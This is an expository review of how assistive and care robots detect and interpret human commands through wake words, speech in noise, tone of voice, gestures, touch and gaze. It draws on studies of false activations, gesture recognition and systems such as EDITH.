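The SCOUT participants pressed a button to talk, so the robot did not have to work out whether they were talking to it. The button is reliable, but it occupies a hand. Engineers have also tried trigger phrases and long pauses, according to *Environmental effects on reliability and accuracy of MFCC based voice recognition* (Birch, Griffiths and Morgan, 2021).

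Home assistants mostly use a trigger phrase, or wake word. According to *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental triggers, a smart speaker continuously analyses the sound around it for a phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". When it detects one, it starts recording and uploads the sound to a remote server, which transcribes the words and interprets them as a command. Some manufacturers have the server check the wake word a second time. A detector set to accept a mumbled "Alexa" will also accept more words that sound like it.

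Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured false alarms by playing 134 hours of television dialogue to seven smart speakers and filming them to see when they lit up. They excluded cases where a character said the wake word. The highest rate for a single programme was 0.95 accidental activations an hour, by a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. Across all the programmes, the most easily triggered devices averaged 0.40 an hour, which would be about two a day in a home with five hours of daily talk or television.

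Many of the triggers sounded something like the wake word. "I'm sorry" activated Apple's speaker, which listens for "Hey Siri", and "come here" activated an Amazon speaker set to respond to "Computer". Unclear speech and foreign languages also caused more activations. When Dubois and colleagues replayed the same audio, most activations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs, so a maker who tests a phrase once and sees no reaction has not shown that the phrase is safe.

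These rates describe the smart speakers of 2020, and the products have since changed. Microsoft has withdrawn Cortana, one of the four assistants tested, from smart speakers. Apple now lets many users say "Siri" without the "Hey", which gives the detector less sound to work with. Manufacturers also keep updating their detection software, so the rate of 0.40 an hour can't be assumed to hold for current devices.

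An accidental activation only opens the microphone. The robot moves only if it then hears something it interprets as a command. Requiring both steps makes a television programme less likely to start a lift by chance, but it also makes a lift harder to stop, because a frightened person is unlikely to remember to say the robot's name first.

Assistants already relax the wake-word requirement in some situations. Several can keep listening for a few seconds after answering so that the user can ask a follow-up question, and some accept a bare "stop" while an alarm is ringing. This works because someone who says "stop" near a ringing alarm very probably means the alarm, whereas the same word at dinner could refer to anything. A mistake also usually does little damage.

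A care robot could do the same and accept "stop" without a wake word whenever it is moving or holding someone. If it lifts people for ten minutes a day and mishears other sounds as "stop" at the 2020 rate of 0.40 an hour, it would halt needlessly about once every two weeks. A one-syllable word is probably harder to detect reliably than "Hey Siri", but even at ten times that rate the robot would halt needlessly only about twice every three days. It would also halt when the user shouts "stop!" at a grandson. Not having to say a name first seems worth these halts, especially if they are short and the robot asks whether to go on.

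The same relaxation would be a mistake for "up" or "keep going". If the robot obeyed these words whenever it heard them, a conversation across the room could restart a lift that the user had just stopped.

### Recognising words in noise

A robot may correctly detect that it is being addressed and still get the words wrong. In the last of the SCOUT experiments, software replaced the experimenter who interpreted the instructions, and it got about a quarter of the words wrong. For example, it transcribed "Turn right 45 degrees" as "turn right for you to grieve". The participants in that experiment used 320 different words in total, while groups of the same size whose instructions a person interpreted each used between 661 and 738. Lukin and colleagues suspect that people resorted to simpler terms or hesitated to try new ones. If so, users will adapt to a poor recogniser, but they may also stop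 giving it information it needs.

Spoken commands are even harder to recognise in factories. Birch and colleagues recorded three women and three men saying "up", "down", "left" and "right" to steer an industrial robot, and mixed the recordings with noise. When workshop machinery noise was below about 61 decibels, the software correctly identified 93.5 per cent of the commands. At 85 decibels, the loudest level tested, it identified 29 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The 15,000 trials combined noise with only 24 spoken commands, so the percentages are less precise than the number of trials suggests.

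Loudness was only part of the problem. The robot's own motors reached about 66 decibels but had little effect. The workshop recording, which combined a lathe, a milling machine, a compressor and other machines, probably had a greater effect because more of its sound was in the same frequency range as speech.

How the software behaved when it was unsure arguably matters more than how often it was wrong. It always chose the closest of its four words, so in heavy noise an "up" could become a "left" and the robot would move the wrong way. In *Assessing Traditional and Deep Learning Voice Recognition Models for Reliable Control*, Kolanur, Khyadad and colleagues (2026) gave their recogniser a third option besides "pick" and "place", for background noise and anything else that was not a valid command. This lets a robot do nothing when it recognises no valid command. Doing nothing is usually right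 if the robot missed an "up", but not if it missed a "stop", because it would then keep moving.

Kolanur and colleagues report 93 per cent accuracy for their own model, compared with 87 per cent for Vosk and 89 per cent for Kaldi, two established speech recognition toolkits. This is weak evidence about factories, because they trained the model on 40 artificial voices and only two commands. The 2021 study is mainly of historical interest, because it compared sounds with stored recordings, a much older technique than current speech recognisers use. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, announced in 2023 that its voice control worked reliably even on a noisy factory floor, but gave no error rates. The system uses headsets or directional microphones with noise cancelling, and some industrial customers were already testing it.

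Birch and colleagues cite the view that an accuracy of 95 per cent or less is a risk for assistance robots. At 93 per cent, a robot misses or mistakes about one command in 14. Repeating the word is of limited help, because the noise that hid the first "stop" is often still there for the second. This is one reason a voice command should not be the only way to stop a robot.

Neither of these two factory recognisers was trained on "stop". The drilling robot had less need for the word, because each command moved its arm by a small fixed step and the arm then halted. The same design would suit some care tasks. A robot that raises a bed a few centimetres for each "up" doesn't depend on hearing "stop" in time. The design wouldn't work for helping a person stand up, which can't be done in such small steps.

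### Measuring tone

Tone is how a person says something, as distinct from the words. Its main components are pitch, loudness, tempo and voice quality. Tempo includes pauses, and voice quality covers whether a voice sounds breathy, creaky or strained.

To measure these, software typically cuts a recording into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long. It estimates pitch from how often the sound wave repeats, which reflects how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and loudness from the energy in each slice. It estimates tempo from the number of syllables per second and the length of the silences. For voice quality, it can measure how irregular the vibrations are and how much of the sound is breath. Another program then compares these measurements with those of recordings that people have given labels such as "angry" or "hesitant". Because listeners chose the labels, the program's output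 reflects how a voice sounds to them, which is not always how the speaker feels.

Traditional speech recognisers discard much of the information about tone so that they can recognise a word whether someone drawls it or snaps it. The software that Birch and colleagues tested stretches and compresses recordings in time until they line up, so a slow "down" matches a quick one. Kolanur and colleagues even out the volume before recognition, which removes most of the difference between a mutter and a shout. These steps make words easier to recognise, but a robot that also needs the tone has to measure it from the original sound.

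The design of a voice assistant can also lose the tone. In many systems, one program transcribes speech and a language model processes the transcript. If someone says "keep going" in a strained voice, the model receives only the words unless the first program adds a note about the strain. Newer models can process the sound directly, so their input includes the tone. But a model whose training mostly rewarded correct responses to words may make little use of it.

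A maker can check whether a robot responds to tone of voice by recording the same person saying "keep going" in a relaxed voice and in a strained one, then comparing what the robot does. If it behaves identically, it is using only the words. The test should also include sentences whose words and tone disagree, because a model that correctly labels "I'm furious!" as angry may have relied entirely on the word "furious".

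Both people and software can recognise anger in a voice more often than chance, and people can do this even in a language they don't understand. But much of the research has used actors, whose anger tends to be clearer than that of someone trying to be polite to a nurse. Accuracy on acted recordings is therefore a poor guide to how well a robot would recognise anger in a bedroom.

Hesitation is easier to measure than anger because pauses have a definite length, but a pause can have many causes. Bonial and colleagues discuss a participant who said "move forward", paused for 0.41 seconds, and added "ten feet". They took the pause as a sign of low confidence, but they also knew the robot had just failed to understand the participant's previous instruction. Without that context, the pause could have meant only that the participant was estimating the distance.

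### A shouted "no!", a doubtful "fine" and a gruff voice

Suppose a robot is lifting its user and somebody shouts "no!". The word is a command if the speaker means it for the robot, but it is more ambiguous than "stop" because it could be an answer to a question from the next room. A sudden loud voice close to a moving robot suggests that something may be wrong. This justifies overriding the instruction to lift and halting briefly, without first working out what the speaker meant.

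The robot may have to react to the shout without recognising the word. Birch's volunteers spoke firmly but did not shout, and a recogniser trained on calm speech may do badly on a scream. A separate detector for sudden loud voices would be cruder but would still work when the word was unintelligible. It would need to allow for distance, since a normal voice beside the microphone can be louder than a shout from the hall. People also raise their voices in noisy surroundings, so the user of a robot with a whining motor may always sound alarmed.

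A robot can act on a doubtful "fine", but cautiously. If the robot asks, "Shall I go a little faster?" and the user says "fine" slowly after a long pause, the user has agreed. Refusing to speed up at all would be presumptuous, because people are entitled to agree to things they are not enthusiastic about. But "a little faster" doesn't specify how much, and the user's tone is a good reason to choose the smallest increase or to say "tell me if it's too fast".

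The strained "keep going" from the user in the chair is likewise a reason to lift more slowly. It is only weak evidence that the user wants to stop, because the effort of getting up makes many people sound strained.

Some people sound angry or impatient whenever they speak. If a user growls "cup of tea" every morning, the robot should bring the tea without apologising, asking what is wrong or handing over the cup more cautiously than usual. To ignore the growl, it has to compare the voice with that person's normal way of speaking, not with an average for everybody. Adapting to a speaker is not new. The software in the factory study stored separate recordings for each person, and Dubois and colleagues found some evidence that Amazon's smart speakers adapted to voices they had heard before.

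A personal baseline takes time to build, so the robot will probably misjudge a gruff visitor at first. A baseline that keeps updating can also hide gradual change. If a user's voice becomes more strained over several months because standing up hurts more, the robot will come to treat the strain as normal. It could keep an older baseline for comparison, but storing months of voice data raises privacy problems, and in some settings the law limits what a machine may infer about emotions.

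## Gestures and touch

Gestures can work where speech fails. In *Analysis of Task-Based Gestures in Human-Robot Interaction* (2013), Haddadi, Croft and colleagues note that assembly plants are often loud, that some areas require earplugs, and that coworkers there often use hand signals. Someone too short of breath to speak can still raise a palm. But people move their hands all the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to a robot.

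### Which gestures can be commands

Psychologists have classified gestures in several ways. Obaid, Kistler and colleagues review the main schemes in *A Framework for User-Defined Body Gestures to Control a Humanoid Robot* and find no universal standard. To decide what a robot should obey, it helps to distinguish between gestures with an agreed meaning, pointing, gestures that accompany speech, and movements that aren't communication.

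A gesture with an agreed meaning, such as a raised palm or a beckoning hand, can be a command by itself. The robot in *Enabling Intuitive Human-Robot Teaming Using Augmented Reality and Gesture Control* (2019) drops its current command and stops when the user holds out an open palm. But in *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested a robot that hands things to people, the user held out an open palm to receive the object. The two gestures differ mainly in whether the palm faces the robot or the ceiling. A robot that confused them might push a glass towards someone who was trying to stop it.

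Pointing shows a robot which object or place a person means, but not what to do, so it usually needs words to form a complete command. Words can also depend on pointing, as in "put it there". *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026) describes people saying "make a shelf here" while touching a spot on a wall. By the end of the study, eight of the 12 participants clearly preferred to mix speech, gesture and touch. Pointing can be a complete command if the task is already clear, for instance when the robot has just asked "which cup?". *DeicticVLA* (2026) treats words alone, words with pointing, and pointing alone as separate ways to instruct a robot.

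People also gesture as they speak, beating time or tracing a shape in the air. These gestures can only supplement the words. If a user says "up a bit" with thumb and finger almost touching, the robot has a good reason to make the movement small, but it could infer very little from the hand shape alone.

A gesture recogniser must also be able to ignore movements that communicate nothing, such as scratching, spasms and tremor. In *Body Gesture Recognition to Control a Social Mobile Robot*, Laplaza, Romero and colleagues (2023) gave their recogniser a category for random movements, much as Kolanur and colleagues did for background noise. Its F1 score for that category was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score.

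The psychologist David McNeill divided a gesture into a preparation, in which the hand moves into position; a stroke, which carries the meaning; sometimes a hold; and a retraction. A scratch is easiest to mistake for a raised palm during the preparation, so a robot that waits for the stroke will mistake fewer movements for commands but react later.

### What people do when they can choose

Designers often used to invent gesture commands themselves. In a gesture elicitation study, they instead show people an effect and ask which gesture should cause it. *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) cites reviews that found more than 267 of these studies, with an average of 25 participants each.

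In *User-defined body gestures for navigational control of a humanoid robot* (2012), Obaid, Häring and colleagues studied which gestures people would use to command Nao, a small humanoid robot. They showed 35 people in Germany videos of the robot performing eleven actions, including turning, sitting down, speeding up and stopping, and asked for a gesture that would make it do each one. After each gesture, an experimenter triggered the action remotely. This produced 385 gestures.

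To measure how far people agreed, the researchers put identical gestures for an action into groups. They divided the size of each group by the number of participants, squared the results and added them up:

agreement score = sum of (group size ÷ number of participants)²

Suppose 18 people propose gestures for "stop". Seven choose the same gesture, four choose another, two choose a third, two choose a fourth, and the other three each choose a different one. The score is (49 + 16 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 324, or about 0.23. If everybody chose the same gesture, it would be 1, and if all 18 chose different gestures, it would be 1/18.

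The overall score in the study was also 0.23, both for the 17 participants with some experience of robots or motion tracking and for the 18 without. This is low. An action's score is at least the square of the share of participants who chose the most popular gesture, so if the score is 0.23, fewer than half can have chosen that gesture. A robot that recognised only that gesture would miss most people's first attempt.

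To tell the robot to stop, the less experienced participants most often stretched an arm forward with an open hand. This gesture has no direction, so it avoids a confusion that arose with pointing. When people facing the robot pointed to their right, some meant their own right and others meant the robot's. The less experienced participants also often acted out what they wanted, for example by sitting down to make the robot sit, but someone who needs help to stand can't ask for it by standing up.

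For *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (2026), Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues surveyed 124 people, showing them videos of nine gestures that a pedestrian might make to a driverless car. The raised palm received the highest rating, 5.87 out of 7. When asked which gesture went best with the spoken command "stop", 86 per cent of participants chose the single palm and another 8 per cent chose two palms. Agreement was much stronger than in the Nao study, but choosing from nine videos is easier than inventing a gesture.

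### From agreed gestures to recognised ones

Even if people agree on a gesture, the robot still has to recognise it. Obaid and colleagues built a recogniser for the gestures of their less experienced participants and tested it with 22 new people, who practised each gesture from a video and performed it twice in front of a Kinect, a depth camera originally made for video games. Of the 44 stop gestures, the system recognised 32, mistook five for other gestures and missed seven, an accuracy of 73 per cent. Its accuracy for "slow down" was 96 per cent.

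The stop gesture did worse because the software had to count fingers, which was harder than tracking an arm. The hand had to stay in front of the body for at least a second, with at least three fingers visible for the last half second. Cameras and software have improved since, but designers still have to choose how long the hand must stay in place. A shorter hold would stop the robot sooner, but it would also make the robot stop more often for hands that were only passing.

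The people in this test were mostly young, had just practised, and stood a metre and a half from the camera. When someone is halfway out of a chair, a robot's arm may block its camera's view of their hand. A wearable sensor avoids that problem. In *OpenZilo* (2026), ten participants wore a smart ring and stopped a moving robot with a brief upward hand movement. The robot typically responded 1.3 to 1.6 seconds after a spoken command ended, and sooner after a gesture. But a robot that treated every such movement as "stop" would also halt when its user lifted a hand to reach for an armrest.

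Laplaza and colleagues gave ten volunteers only a vague description of each message, such as "stop" or "yes", and let them choose how to express it. The recogniser they then trained made a more worrying error, because it could not tell "stop" from "yes". The arm is in much the same position for both and only the hand differs, but the software relied mainly on the body's joints. They tested it on just one of the ten volunteers, so the exact scores mean little, but this explanation is plausible. If a robot with this weakness asked whether to carry on, it could mistake a raised palm for "yes".

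Gestures collected from ordinary work may not include "stop", the most important command. Haddadi and colleagues asked three people to direct a worker with one hand and no words while the worker fitted parts to a car door. They saw 15 gestures and kept nine that the task needed and that all three people used repeatedly, such as "pick up", "place" and "swap". None of the nine means "stop", presumably because nothing in the task went wrong.

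They then had a robot arm wearing a stuffed glove make the nine gestures to 12 people, to test how well people understand robots. Participants easily understood gestures that showed where a part should go, but "reorient", which asks for a part to be turned, succeeded in only 25 per cent of cases. People have to guess more from a rotating hand than from one that moves from a part to an empty slot. *On the Design of Human-Robot Collaboration Gestures* (2024) warns that gestures taken from the research literature often lack thorough validation for work with robots.

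### Is there a universal stop gesture?

The evidence for the raised palm comes from a narrow group of people. All the participants in the Nao study were from Germany. Clérigo and colleagues recruited mainly through Portuguese networks, and three quarters of their participants were aged 20 to 24. Neither result shows that people in Japan or Nigeria would do the same.

Some gestures change meaning across borders. In Greece, thrusting an open palm with spread fingers at someone is a traditional insult called the *moutza*. Many Bulgarians shake their heads for "yes" and nod for "no". Gesture conventions also differ between jobs, such as crane work and traffic policing.

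These differences matter less for stopping than for starting or continuing. If an angry user makes a *moutza* at a robot and the robot halts, it does little harm, and the user may well have wanted it to halt. If the robot asks a Bulgarian user whether to continue lifting and takes a nod for "yes", it keeps lifting when the user wants it to stop.

So a robot can accept several stop gestures and doesn't need a universal one. The shared set can include one palm, two palms and the violent waving that stops Canadian trains. Each added gesture will cause some false alarms, so the halts should be short. To start a movement, the robot should rely on gestures that the particular user has chosen. Obaid and colleagues suggest letting people record their own gestures, which would also help users who can't raise an arm. Visitors won't have recorded any, so they would still need the shared set.

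### How well current models read gestures

General-purpose AI models could in principle recognise gestures they weren't specifically programmed to recognise. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested three vision-language models, which take in images and text, on clips of traffic gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow". The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, while licensed drivers who described the same clips reached 0.70.

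In an informal trial, a version of ChatGPT said that a man signalling a car to stop might be trying to stop something or keep his balance. It also described a girl with her arms at her sides as waving or pointing. Adjusting the camera would not prevent false alarms like this one, in which the model reports a gesture that nobody made.

This is weak evidence about today's models. The test used eight short clips of one actor in front of a white wall, and the models were small enough to run inside a car without an internet connection. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) also concludes that such models are not reliable enough for safety-critical use, but it adds little because it draws on the same clips. The best models have improved greatly since, but a robot that must react within a fraction of a second may still need a small one.

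The evidence on pointing is better. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with more than 11,000 questions about real and simulated scenes in which a hand points at something, viewed as if through a camera in smart glasses. People answered 95.9 per cent correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.2 Instant 59.3 per cent. Random answers scored 30.2 per cent. The models often chose the object closest to the hand or the most eye-catching one instead of following the line of the finger. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) reports the same weakness for video, when someone asks "what is this?" and only a finger shows what "this" is.

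Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, and the weakness seems fixable. When Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on their simulated scenes, its score rose from 58 to 78 per cent.

Models that control robots have improved with similar help. Liu and colleagues put a peach, a mango and a carrot in front of a robot running a vision-language-action model. A person pointed at one, and the robot had to pick it up and place it in the person's open hand. The unaided model moved towards the right object in 14 of 30 trials, not far above the ten expected from guessing, and completed no handovers. Their GIVE system draws the hand's skeleton and a line extending the index finger onto the camera image, and uses a second model to describe the gesture in words. With GIVE, the robot chose correctly in 26 trials and completed 80 per cent of the handovers.

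GIVE calls the second model only after a gesture has stayed the same for one second. That delay is fine for a handover but slow for an emergency. The trials did not include a stop gesture.

A robot can also seem to follow a gesture while responding to something else. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded people working alongside robots controlled by human operators, and trained models on the recordings. In an early version, the person pointed immediately after giving the instruction. The trained robot then started to move before anyone had pointed, because it had not learned from the recordings to wait for the gesture. When the researchers varied the delay, the robot learned to wait, even for gestures that came four minutes later. Testers should therefore raise a palm at unexpected moments, and also withhold the gesture at moments when it would usually come.

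A separate check can stop a robot without relying on the model that moves it. In *Tripwire* (2026), a second model examines about four camera images a second. If a hand reaches towards the robot's arm, the check halts the robot, which resumes once no hand has been visible for two seconds. This suits a hand that is merely in the way, but if the user raised a palm to signal a stop, the robot would start again two seconds after they lowered it, even though nobody had said it could.

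### When words and gestures disagree

*LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) measured what happens when instructions are wrong or contradictory. A simulated robot searched for an object that a person had indicated with words, a pointing gesture, or both.

| Instruction | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| Words and pointing | 89% |
| Words only | 71% |
| Pointing only | 62% |
| None | 48% |
| Wrong pointing | 17% |
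| Wrong words | 9% |
| Words and pointing in conflict | 2% |

The robot needs both sources because pointing is imprecise. The team's best method averages the directions from the eye, shoulder and elbow to the wrist. On a set of recorded pointing gestures, it was off by 14 degrees on average, or about half a metre for an object two metres away.

To combine speech and gesture, the robot scores how well each object fits the words and how well it fits the gesture, then multiplies the two scores. This works well when the words and the gesture are both roughly right. But suppose a user says "the red cup" while pointing at a blue bowl, and a red bowl stands between them. The red cup might score 0.9 for the words and 0.1 for the gesture, and the blue bowl the reverse, so each ends up with 0.09. The red bowl scores 0.5 for both, which gives it 0.25, so the robot chooses it even though the user neither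 named it nor pointed at it.

A robot that fetches things should therefore check whether the user's signals disagree before it combines them by multiplication. Multiplication is even less suitable when a user says "keep going" while raising a palm, because a compromise such as lifting at half speed could be wrong whichever signal the user meant. None of these tests included that combination.

Clérigo and colleagues propose that a mismatch between a spoken command and a gesture should put the vehicle into a fail-safe state or lead to no action. These responses have the same result for a parked car, but for a moving one "no action" could mean driving on. Their survey also shows that an apparent mismatch can make sense. Four people paired "go ahead" with a raised palm, and one participant pointed out that "go ahead" could be taken as telling a pedestrian to cross. A palm towards the car would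 fit that reading.

### How a robot feels a push

Touch differs from other gestures because it can move the robot whether or not the robot understands it. A robot arm doesn't need a sensitive skin to detect touch. Many arms measure the torque, or turning force, at each joint. Software calculates the torque that each joint should need for the current movement, given the arm's weight, acceleration and friction, and subtracts it from the measurement:

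external torque = measured torque − expected torque

A push of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, can add 10 newton-metres of torque at a joint half a metre away. A push in another direction produces a different pattern of torques across the joints. If the robot has located the contact, it can calculate the force from these torques. Engineers write the relationship as τ = JᵀF, where τ is the list of external torques, F is the force, and the matrix J describes how turning each joint moves the point of contact.

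Any error in the robot's expected torque registers as a push. This is a serious problem for a robot helping someone stand, because it can't predict how much of their own weight the person will support from one moment to the next. If the person's knees weaken, the arm may register the same downward force as if they were deliberately pushing it away.

Engineers usually tell a deliberate push from an accidental bump by how the force changes over time. A collision tends to produce a sharp peak that lasts a fraction of a second, while someone who wants to move the robot's arm builds up force more slowly and keeps pushing. Software can separate the two by filtering fast changes from slow ones or by learning from labelled examples. A simple filter will misclassify a frightened shove, which is as abrupt as a collision but may well be deliberate.

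Software can accurately tell deliberate movements apart. In *Hands-On Robotics*, Pascher, Saad and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people to hold a robot arm and either draw an "S" or a "W" with it or give it one of two kinds of handshake. Their software identified the gesture from the position, speed and effort of the arm's seven joints, with an F1 score of 0.99. The score was 0.91 for people whose movements it had not trained on.

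These figures don't show how well a robot can recognise accidental contact, because nobody bumped into the arm. The arm was also in a mode that let people move it freely, and it never moved on its own. Pascher and colleagues suggest that such gestures could interrupt an unwanted task, but drawing a letter took almost two seconds, and few people would think of it while a robot was hurting them.

A robot often doesn't need to know whether a push was deliberate before it first responds. If its arm is empty, giving way is sensible in both cases. Whether the push was deliberate matters for what the robot does afterwards.

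### Learning from a push

A conventional controller treats a push on a robot's arm as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its planned path. If a robot carries a mug too high above a table and the user presses its arm down, the arm rises again as soon as the user lets go.

In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that the robot should treat the push as information about what the person wants. The robot begins with a list of features that might matter, such as the mug's height, its tilt and its distance from the user. It gives each feature a weight and plans the path with the best weighted total. When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates the path they would prefer and adjusts the weights:

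new weights = old weights + learning rate × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

If the corrected path is lower, the weight on height falls, and the robot carries the mug lower for the rest of the task. Similarly, a user who pushes a care robot's hand off a sore rib presumably wants it to stay off. The method doesn't require the user to have intended a message, because a push that is only a cue can still reveal a preference.

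But people can't push very precisely. Someone who presses the mug down will often tilt it as well, and the robot could conclude that they like it tilted. In a 2018 follow-up, the same group let each push change only one weight. Andreea Bobu and colleagues later made the robot learn less from pushes that none of the listed features explains. This should also limit what a robot learns from a flinch that knocks its arm.

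*HINT-Blimp* (2026) applies the idea to a robotic blimp. Five people each tried to send it to one of eight places by pushing it, speaking, or doing both. When they could do both, all five independently chose to push the blimp roughly the right way and then use a spoken command to specify which of the remaining places they meant. As with "put it there", neither signal had to be complete. Four of the five preferred this to using one method alone.

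A floating blimp can treat every push as a request to move, but a robot helping someone to stand can't, because people press down on whatever is supporting them. If the robot lowered its arm in response, it would sink just as the user needed it to hold firm. During a lift, it should treat downward force as a sign that the user needs support, unless they also say or signal that they want to go down.

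## Gaze

People can stop talking or keep their hands still, but open eyes always point at something, so a machine that acted on every look would act constantly. Interface designers have called this the Midas touch problem since 1990, after the king whose touch turned even his food to gold.

People shift their gaze roughly three times a second, or about 10,000 times an hour. If a robot mistook one look in a thousand for a command, it would do something unwanted about ten times an hour. Speech and gestures are easier to interpret because people produce them far less often. Gaze is also more ambiguous than a gesture such as a raised palm, because people look at things mainly to see them. Someone may look at a cup because they want it, because it is close to the edge of the table, or because the robot's arm has just moved past it.

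### Confirming a look

The most common remedy, according to *Eyes on Many* (2026), is dwell time, where the machine acts only after the person has looked at the same thing for a set period. *Investigating the Effect of Encumbrance on Gaze- and Touch-based Target Acquisition* (2025) describes a version for handheld devices. When the user's gaze lands on a target, a 500-millisecond timer starts. If fewer than 70 per cent of the gaze measurements stay within the target, the timer resets. Otherwise, the software selects the target if the average position of the measurements is also inside it.

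A gaze interface can select an object once a person has looked at it for a set time, called the dwell time. With a dwell time of half a second, selecting an object takes about as long as tapping a target while walking. But eyes often rest on an object for up to half a second anyway, so a person who looks at something slightly longer than usual will select it unintentionally. A longer dwell time reduces this problem, but people then have to stare, and choosing ten objects at two seconds each takes at least 20 seconds.

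In *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing*, Dastgheib and Pourmahdian (2026) had 69 people select highlighted targets on a screen. The error rate was 19.1 per cent with a 500-millisecond dwell, compared with 1.8 per cent for clicking. Nearly all the dwell errors were unintended selections, whereas nearly all the clicking errors were misses. At an error rate of 19.1 per cent, someone choosing five objects in a row would get them all right only about a third of the time. Dwell also had a lower throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, at 4.73 bits per second against 5.17 for clicking.

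Participants in this experiment controlled the cursor with a mouse or trackpad, even in the gaze trials, where software added the jitter and delay of an eye tracker. The results show how jitter and delay affect dwell selection, but not how often people's eyes linger on something out of curiosity.

In *Pinch, Click, or Dwell*, by Mutasim, Batmaz and Stuerzlinger, people in virtual reality did point with their eyes. Dwell caused the fewest errors of the three selection methods but was significantly slower than clicking a button. Pinching finger and thumb together was somewhat slower and less accurate than the button, though not significantly. It isn't clear why dwell did so much better here, but the simulated jitter in the other experiment may have been harsher than real eye jitter. Both experiments were target-selection exercises, in which people have little reason to look at anything except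 the target, whereas in a kitchen they have many other things to look at.

For people who can press a button, confirming a selection that way seems better than dwell, which means holding the gaze on the target. In virtual reality, Nukarinen, Kangas and colleagues (2018) found that gaze with a button on a hand-held controller beat dwell, though pointing with the controller beat both.

When people confirm a gaze selection with a pinch, their eyes may leave the target before their fingers close, or reach it too late. *Sticky and Magnetic* (Collins, 2026) tested two corrections with nine people. One allows a short gap between the look and the pinch, and the other selects a target when the gaze lands near it. The corrections significantly reduced errors without slowing people down, but the second made users aim less carefully. Less careful aim may not matter in a game, but it could lead a robot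 fetching medicine to bring the neighbouring bottle.

Speech is the most natural way to confirm a gaze selection to a robot. Someone can look at a cup and say "that one" while keeping both hands on a walking frame. But speaking takes time, and the speech recogniser can make errors, which could easily outnumber a button's in a noisy room.

When a system combines gaze with a button press, a pinch or a spoken word, it uses gaze only to identify the object the person means. The other signal, which people seldom give by accident, triggers the action.

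### Selecting, addressing and commanding

Gaze is best used to select an object. When a user says "Give me that screwdriver," the words are already a command, and the robot only needs gaze to tell which screwdriver the user means. If it picks the wrong one, the user can usually say so before any harm is done.

Gaze can also suggest that a person is addressing the robot. If a user says "up" while looking at the robot, the word is more likely to be meant for it than if the user is looking at someone else. But people also watch a moving robot without wanting anything from it, and they talk to it while watching their own feet. A robot could reasonably require a look as well as a word before it starts a movement, but it should obey "stop" without a look, because a frightened person may be looking at whatever frightened them.

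A robot can also use gaze to check whether someone is paying attention. Before swinging its arm across a table, it could wait until the person opposite has looked up. If it misjudges the look, the person may not notice the arm coming, so the robot should still move slowly and watch for contact.

When gaze alone serves as a command, only its duration distinguishes it from ordinary looking. This may be good enough for typing on a screen or switching on a lamp, which the user can switch off again, but not for lifting someone out of a chair. The balance of risk and benefit is different for people who can communicate only with their eyes.

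### A robot that follows glances

In *EDITH* (June 2026), Lee, Choi and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, introduced a robot system that combines brief spoken requests with pointing and gaze. The user wears smart glasses that stream first-person video, gaze and speech to a two-armed robot.

EDITH has a hierarchical policy, in which one model decides what to do and another controls the movements. The first is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose vision-language model. Every eight seconds it receives the latest stretch of video, with a marker for where the user was looking and captions of what they said. It turns any request into subtasks. Each subtask has a written instruction, such as "pick up the driver with a hexagonal tip", and a keyframe, the video frame that shows most clearly which object the user meant.

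The subtasks go into a queue. A vision-language-action model carries them out in order and continually estimates the probability that the current one is complete. When the estimate exceeds 0.8, the model moves on to the next.

The second model gets a keyframe because the first model often describes the wrong object. In the June version, removing the keyframe lowered the success rate by about 50 percentage points on average. During training, the team sometimes made the instruction vague and sometimes blanked out the keyframe so that the second model would learn to use both.

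Lee and colleagues tested EDITH on three tasks with real objects:

- In the muffin task, a person pointed at three of six muffins, and the robot had to put them on a plate that the person was holding.
- In the tumbler task, the person pointed at two tumblers and the basket that each should go into.
- In the tool task, the person was assembling a stand and asked for a screwdriver, and later a metal part, by glancing at it and saying something like "give me that driver".

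In the current version of the paper, EDITH completed 48.6 per cent of trials on average. Robots that used only language averaged less than 7 per cent, but the instruction they heard, "give me this muffin, this muffin, and this muffin", did not identify which muffins to pick. A robot choosing at random would pick the right three in the right order once in 120 attempts.

The EDITH project page has a fairer comparison from the June version, in which a language-only robot received a full description of each object:

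| Task | How the user identified objects to EDITH | EDITH | Full descriptions, language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffins | Pointing | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Tumblers | Pointing | 45.8% | 43.8% |
| Tools | Gaze | 83.3% | 56.3% |

The tool task is the best evidence that gaze can select objects, because the user didn't point. In a study with 16 other people, participants also rated the tool task as taking less mental effort with EDITH (an average of 2.2 out of 7) than with full descriptions (4.6).

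EDITH averaged 59.7 per cent in June, higher than in the current version. Two people ran the June trials and four ran the later ones. Two of those four had not helped collect the training data, which may explain much of the decline. EDITH also did worse with people who were taller or shorter than those in its training data. Its success rate fell by half in the muffin task and by about a quarter in the tool task, probably because height affects how people point more than how they look at things.

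To test EDITH with distracted users, Lee and colleagues had people alternate between reading a text message and asking for a muffin. EDITH did about as well as it had without distractions. A comparison system, which used a single model to control the robot directly from video and gaze, did 17.8 per cent worse than it had without them. They attribute EDITH's robustness to its separate first model, which picks out the moments when the user is asking for something.

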